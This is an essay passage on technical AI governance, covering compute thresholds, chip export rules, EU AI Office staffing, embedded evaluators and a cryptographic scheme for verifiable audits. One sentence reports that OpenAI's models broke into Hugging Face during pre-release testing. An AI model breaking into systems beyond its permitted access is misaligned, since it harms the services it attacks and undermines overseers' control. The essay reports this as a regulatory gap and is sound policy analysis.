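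The most pointed recommendation is that government AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office should do their own research beyond evaluations. An institute that only tests models might find that one is dangerous but have no way to check whether a company had stopped training the next one.

### Is this techno-solutionism?

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the word "solutionism" in 2013. In 2019 Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues described a "solutionism trap" in work on fair machine learning, in which computer scientists fail to notice that the best answer may not involve technology. Technical AI governance, with its list of 101 technical questions, is open to the same criticism, though none of these writers were discussing that field.

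Reuel and Bucknall accept much of it. They present the tools as aids to political solutions, and interface's summary adds that a purely techno-solutionist approach "is unlikely to succeed". They also concede that some of the tools conflict with each other and that governments could use some of them for surveillance. Records of what people ask a chatbot would help researchers measure its harms, but they contain private conversations. A chip that reports its location could help enforce an export ban, but it could also help a government find computers that dissidents use.

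Some work in the field does recommend non-technical answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, considers more than 20 ways to check whether countries are obeying a ban on certain AI research, including international search warrants, spying and automated reviews of training code. Whistleblower protection stands out as easy to introduce and requires no technical research. The rest of the list shows why the worry about surveillance is serious, since a government would be checking which ideas scientists are working on.

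The reply mostly doesn't address the problem that existing tools can influence which policies a government chooses. Compute thresholds, for instance, are attractive partly because companies can easily count FLOP. Bucknall similarly complains that people argued over whether watermarks could work before deciding what they were for. This matters especially for text watermarks, because anyone can reword text. Bucknall proposes that policymakers tell researchers what they are trying to achieve, as well as receiving advice from them. This would probably help, but researchers will still be tempted by problems they know how to solve.

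### What grew from it

In Vancouver in July 2025, Bucknall, Soder, Reuel and five others held the first ICML workshop on technical AI governance. According to ICML, every paper went to both technical and policy reviewers. Soder announced beforehand, in *Technical Infrastructure for AI oversight*, that officials from the American, British and Canadian AI institutes and the EU AI Office were due to take part. The organisers' event page, *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (TAIG @ ICML, 2025), lists 225 attendees at the evening social.

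Soder and Kevin Wei organised the second workshop, in Seoul in July 2026. It was one of 44 workshops that ICML chose from 247 proposals.

The papers include examples of all three uses in the 2024 definition. Peter Barnett identifies a need to act soon in a 2026 paper, arguing that governments should start tracking chips now because they could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI as chips spread and algorithms improve. Robi Rahman's paper on distributed training informs a choice between policies. Rahman simulated training spread over many sites, each too small to trigger monitoring, and found that less than $4 billion of hardware could pass 10^26 FLOP. That is expensive, but a government or company determined to evade the rules could afford it. A compute threshold would therefore need support from chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. The data-centre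 fingerprints and Cankaya's exact reproduction of outputs are attempts to enhance governance options.

These examples all come from MIRI, so they focus mostly on treaties and chips. Its researchers presented *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) at the 2025 workshop and described it as preliminary. The audit prototype from Schnabl and colleagues is closer to what a regulator could use under existing law.

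*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also uses this format. It lists 16 problems with models that anyone can download, in categories that overlap heavily with those in the 2024 grid. Stephen Casper worked on both reports.

Soder and Wei say that the field still lacks a consistent venue of its own, and an ICML workshop has to compete for its place each year. But attendance at a Washington policy conference run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, grew from more than 150 people in 2025 to more than 200 in March 2026. Many of the 2026 sessions discussed a problem raised in the position paper. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), evaluations, standards and safety frameworks were "not keeping pace" with what policymakers wanted from them.

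## Does government lack technical people, and what can a researcher do about it?

Governments seem to lack technical people, but the statistic in the position paper is weak evidence of this. Better evidence came later from the EU AI Office, which took about two years to reach its originally announced size. The British AI institute hired much faster under looser rules, so the shortage probably depends a lot on how a government hires and pays.

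### What the experts are for

Reuel and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. The first is setting priorities. Governments rely on climate scientists to tell them how fast the planet is warming and on economists to advise on interest rates. They need similar advice on what AI can do and where it is heading. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) partly to provide such advice.

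The second task is operationalisation, which went wrong at Boeing's regulator when the 737 MAX's flight software ended up in a low-risk category. But congressional investigators also found that the regulator had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing employees and that Boeing had withheld important information about the software, so better engineers at the regulator would have helped only if they had seen the whole system.

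American limits on chip exports are a clearer example. *Technical governance*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact work, describes how Nvidia got around the first version. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's A100 reached both. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which was legal to export because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, though it had the same processing power.

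The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model on the H800, a newer chip that Nvidia had altered in the same way, so the slower connection evidently wasn't enough of an obstacle. The US dropped the data-speed threshold in October 2023, a year after the first rules. Nvidia's engineers would have looked for a way around any rule, but someone who knew how companies train large models could have written one that was harder to get around.

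The third task is enforcement. A regulator who knows how developers work is more likely to notice a false claim, and companies that expect to get caught are more likely to comply. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which would have required officials to judge whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the developer had followed good practice. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but the AI Office now faces a similar problem when it reads a company's account of how it protects its models.

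### Where PhD graduates go

Reuel and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of people finishing AI PhDs in the US. Fewer than 1% went into government, over 65% into the private sector and more than 25% into academia. In 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20% into academia, according to Stanford's 2024 AI Index, which draws on a later edition of the same annual survey.

This shows where graduates go, but not how many a government needs. Suppose 400 people finish AI PhDs in a year and 1% of them join the government. Those four recruits are more than enough if it has three vacancies, but only a tenth of what it needs if it has forty. Identifying a shortage requires knowing how many posts are empty, how long they stay empty and what work isn't getting done.

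The survey also covers only the first jobs of new PhDs. It leaves out people who join government later in their careers, such as Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, and anyone whose highest degree is a bachelor's or master's. If many government jobs don't need a PhD, as 80,000 Hours claims, the survey covers the wrong group.

### How many people enforce the AI Act?

In the summer of 2026, several reports put the EU's enforcement team at 36 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, used the figure for the unit that evaluates models, which is probably the AI Office's safety unit. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. These two units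 are the closest to enforcement and together have about 72 people. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members*.

The demand for 160 staff by 2030 has a similar problem. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, attributes it to an open letter from eight think tanks. But the number had already appeared in a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare summarised in May, and there it referred to people supervising general-purpose models. It should therefore be compared with the 38, or perhaps the 72, and not with the 145. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed what appears to be the same letter. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, its main request was that the Commission make full use of its powers.

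The Office has grown slowly. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months after it began work, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 were working on the AI Act. Voss wanted more than 200. The Office passed 140 in the first half of 2026, shortly before it gained its enforcement powers.

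More jobs may follow. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the hiring of 38 more people as already under way, but Soares reports that the hiring still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

### Supply, pay or hiring rules?

The British institute is a useful comparison because it recruits the same kind of people. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The AI Office had just over 125 staff at about that time, and it still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024.

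Transformer's interviews point to several causes:

- **Pay.** The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million.
- **Speed.** Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait.
- **Nationality.** Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 member states. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.
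- **Money.** The British institute started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million.

I think the EU's rules and budget explain more of the gap than a worldwide shortage of experts willing to work for a government does. Such a shortage should have made hiring hard for the British institute too, which also can't match what the companies pay, although it can pay more than the usual civil service rates. The citizenship rule also limits the supply of candidates, because many of the best European researchers have moved to the US or work in cities such as London and Paris.

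The comparison is imperfect because the UK institute is in London, where many AI researchers already live, and has no AI law to enforce, so its jobs may involve more research and less paperwork. At least two people have left the AI Office for the UK institute, which helps one government but hurts the other.

The US institute also recruited well at first. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, it hired Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, as head of AI safety within months of its founding. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Reliable recent headcounts are hard to find, so the institute doesn't add much to the comparison.

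More staff would not solve every enforcement problem, because some come from gaps in the law that experts can point out but only lawmakers can close. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026) makes this point in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing a New York Times investigation.

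### Borrowing experts from outside

A government that can't hire enough technical experts can get help from outside experts. The EU now has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a risky model, and the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked on the Open Problems report.

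Governments can also rely on third-party auditors, but Reuel and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were few. Lawfare wrote in May 2026 that there were still few people qualified to evaluate the most capable models.

Some of these evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

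This access is probably better than most regulators have ever had. METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The companies also granted this access by agreement, so a regulator can't count on it lasting. And METR is working inside both companies, as one would expect if there were few organisations to choose from.

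Standards are a harder case because outside experts help decide what the law requires. Reuel and colleagues note that standards bodies rely mostly on people from industry. This is fairly harmless when everyone wants the same thing, such as plugs that fit sockets, but riskier when a stricter standard would cost the people writing it money.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that just over half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) attributes most of the delay to the standards to industry, while parts of industry were using that delay as a reason to postpone the law.

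Campaigners have an interest in blaming industry for the delay, which also had other causes. But the basic worry holds even if everyone acts in good faith, because companies pay their staff to attend years of meetings and universities mostly don't. Even a few more independent researchers could make a difference on a committee like this.

### Six routes for a researcher

Reuel and colleagues suggest three part-time routes and three full-time ones:

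| Route | Time | Examples they gave | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Part | AI Index, international scientific report on AI safety | Both continue |
| Advising | Part | EU scientific panel, UN advisory body | EU panel appointed; UN body finished in 2024 |
| Standards | Part | NIST, CEN, CENELEC, ISO/IEC, IEEE | All still active |
| Government | Full | US AI Talent Surge, EU AI Office, TechCongress and Horizon fellowships | Talent Surge lost its mandate in 2025; AI Office still growing |
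| Think tanks | Full | Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI | Active |
| Founding an organisation | Full | OpenMined, which builds privacy tools | Active |

The Talent Surge was a federal hiring drive that depended on Executive Order 14110. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, still had fellows there in 2025. The institute behind the Horizon fellowship also runs Emerging Tech Policy, a free policy careers website that 80,000 Hours recommends.

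These routes can lead into each other. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Bucknall worked, accepted its largest group of year-long visitors in 2025. People from its programmes went on to work in government, at the US Senate and the UK institute, and in industry, at Google DeepMind (GovAI).

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the lower pay and slower tenure, and suggest that universities and governments offset them by narrowing the pay gap, funding fellowships and interdisciplinary research, and giving auditors legal protection. According to 80,000 Hours, the pay gap widens with seniority, so a recent graduate gives up less pay by leaving industry than someone ten years into a career there.

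### How much expertise does it take?

Working in AI policy takes less technical training than many people assume, according to 80,000 Hours. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, which it published in March 2024, argued that technical people underrate what they could contribute. Experts in Washington had told the organisation that even a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning could be highly sought after.

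The later review repeats this advice and describes the work in more detail. Most decision-makers are generalists, so explaining clearly what a compute threshold does can matter more than being able to train a model. People in these jobs may spend more time writing and talking than building, which some find frustrating. The review also warns that jobs that depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts are less secure. One widely read analysis of a specific problem can establish someone as a credible expert.

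80,000 Hours claims in its review that there are far more open roles than qualified people, but it gives no figures for vacancies or applicants. It isn't a neutral judge, since it recommends this career and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk. I'd put more weight on its account of the day-to-day work, because parts of that account are unflattering.

The 80,000 Hours guide to jobs in Washington, *AI policy in the US government*, suggests that many of them are hard to get. White House posts are among the hardest and often go to people with long-standing connections. Jobs on congressional committees are more competitive than jobs with individual members, while state government jobs are less competitive than federal ones. Someone breaking into a new area might need 20 to 30 informal conversations. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in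 a junior civil service job, because promotion to a useful level takes so long, and considers fellowships one of the best ways in.

So government can be short of technical people while newcomers still face stiff competition for jobs. An office may badly need someone who understands both chips and export law, yet turn away dozens of applicants who understand neither very well. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, and many congressional and political jobs are tied to a party.

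### A worked example: the cryptographer

A table in the Open Problems report matches problems to seven backgrounds: machine-learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. Reuel and Bucknall list 17 problem areas for a cryptographer, including all five on access and six of the eight on verification, but none on operationalisation or ecosystem monitoring.

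One of the 17 is verifiable audits. Suppose an auditor tests a model and finds it safe. The company could then quietly offer the public a different one. Cryptography could help to catch this, roughly as follows:

1. During the audit, the company produces a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, a short code that fixes what they are without revealing them. The auditor checks that it matches the model being tested.
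2. Once the model is in use, the company keeps a record of its answers that it can't change later.
3. The auditor picks some of those answers at random.
4. For each one, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer but reveals nothing else about the weights.

The order matters. If the company knew beforehand which answers the auditor would pick, it could use the audited model only for those.

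If 1% of the answers came from a different model, checking 300 answers would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one of those. But the proofs are slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 proofs would take 75 hours, and today's leading models are probably much larger. Speeding up the proofs is a good problem for a cryptographer who knows little about AI policy. The proofs wouldn't show that the auditor's original tests were any good, which is a problem for machine-learning researchers.

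I suggest starting with part-time research. A faster proof is publishable in cryptography in its own right, so an academic could work on it without falling behind on tenure. I would then ask an auditor or someone at the AI Office whether they would use such a proof, before spending years on it. They might prefer the sealed hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used, which is faster but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

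After that, the choice depends on citizenship and preference. An EU citizen could apply to the AI Office, while someone from elsewhere would do better to look at the UK institute. Someone who wants to build a product could start an auditing company, and someone who prefers to stay in academia could join a standards committee and help define what counts as proof. Those who enjoy explaining technical ideas such as zero-knowledge proofs to non-specialists could consider a congressional fellowship, if they are eligible, though the job may involve little cryptography.
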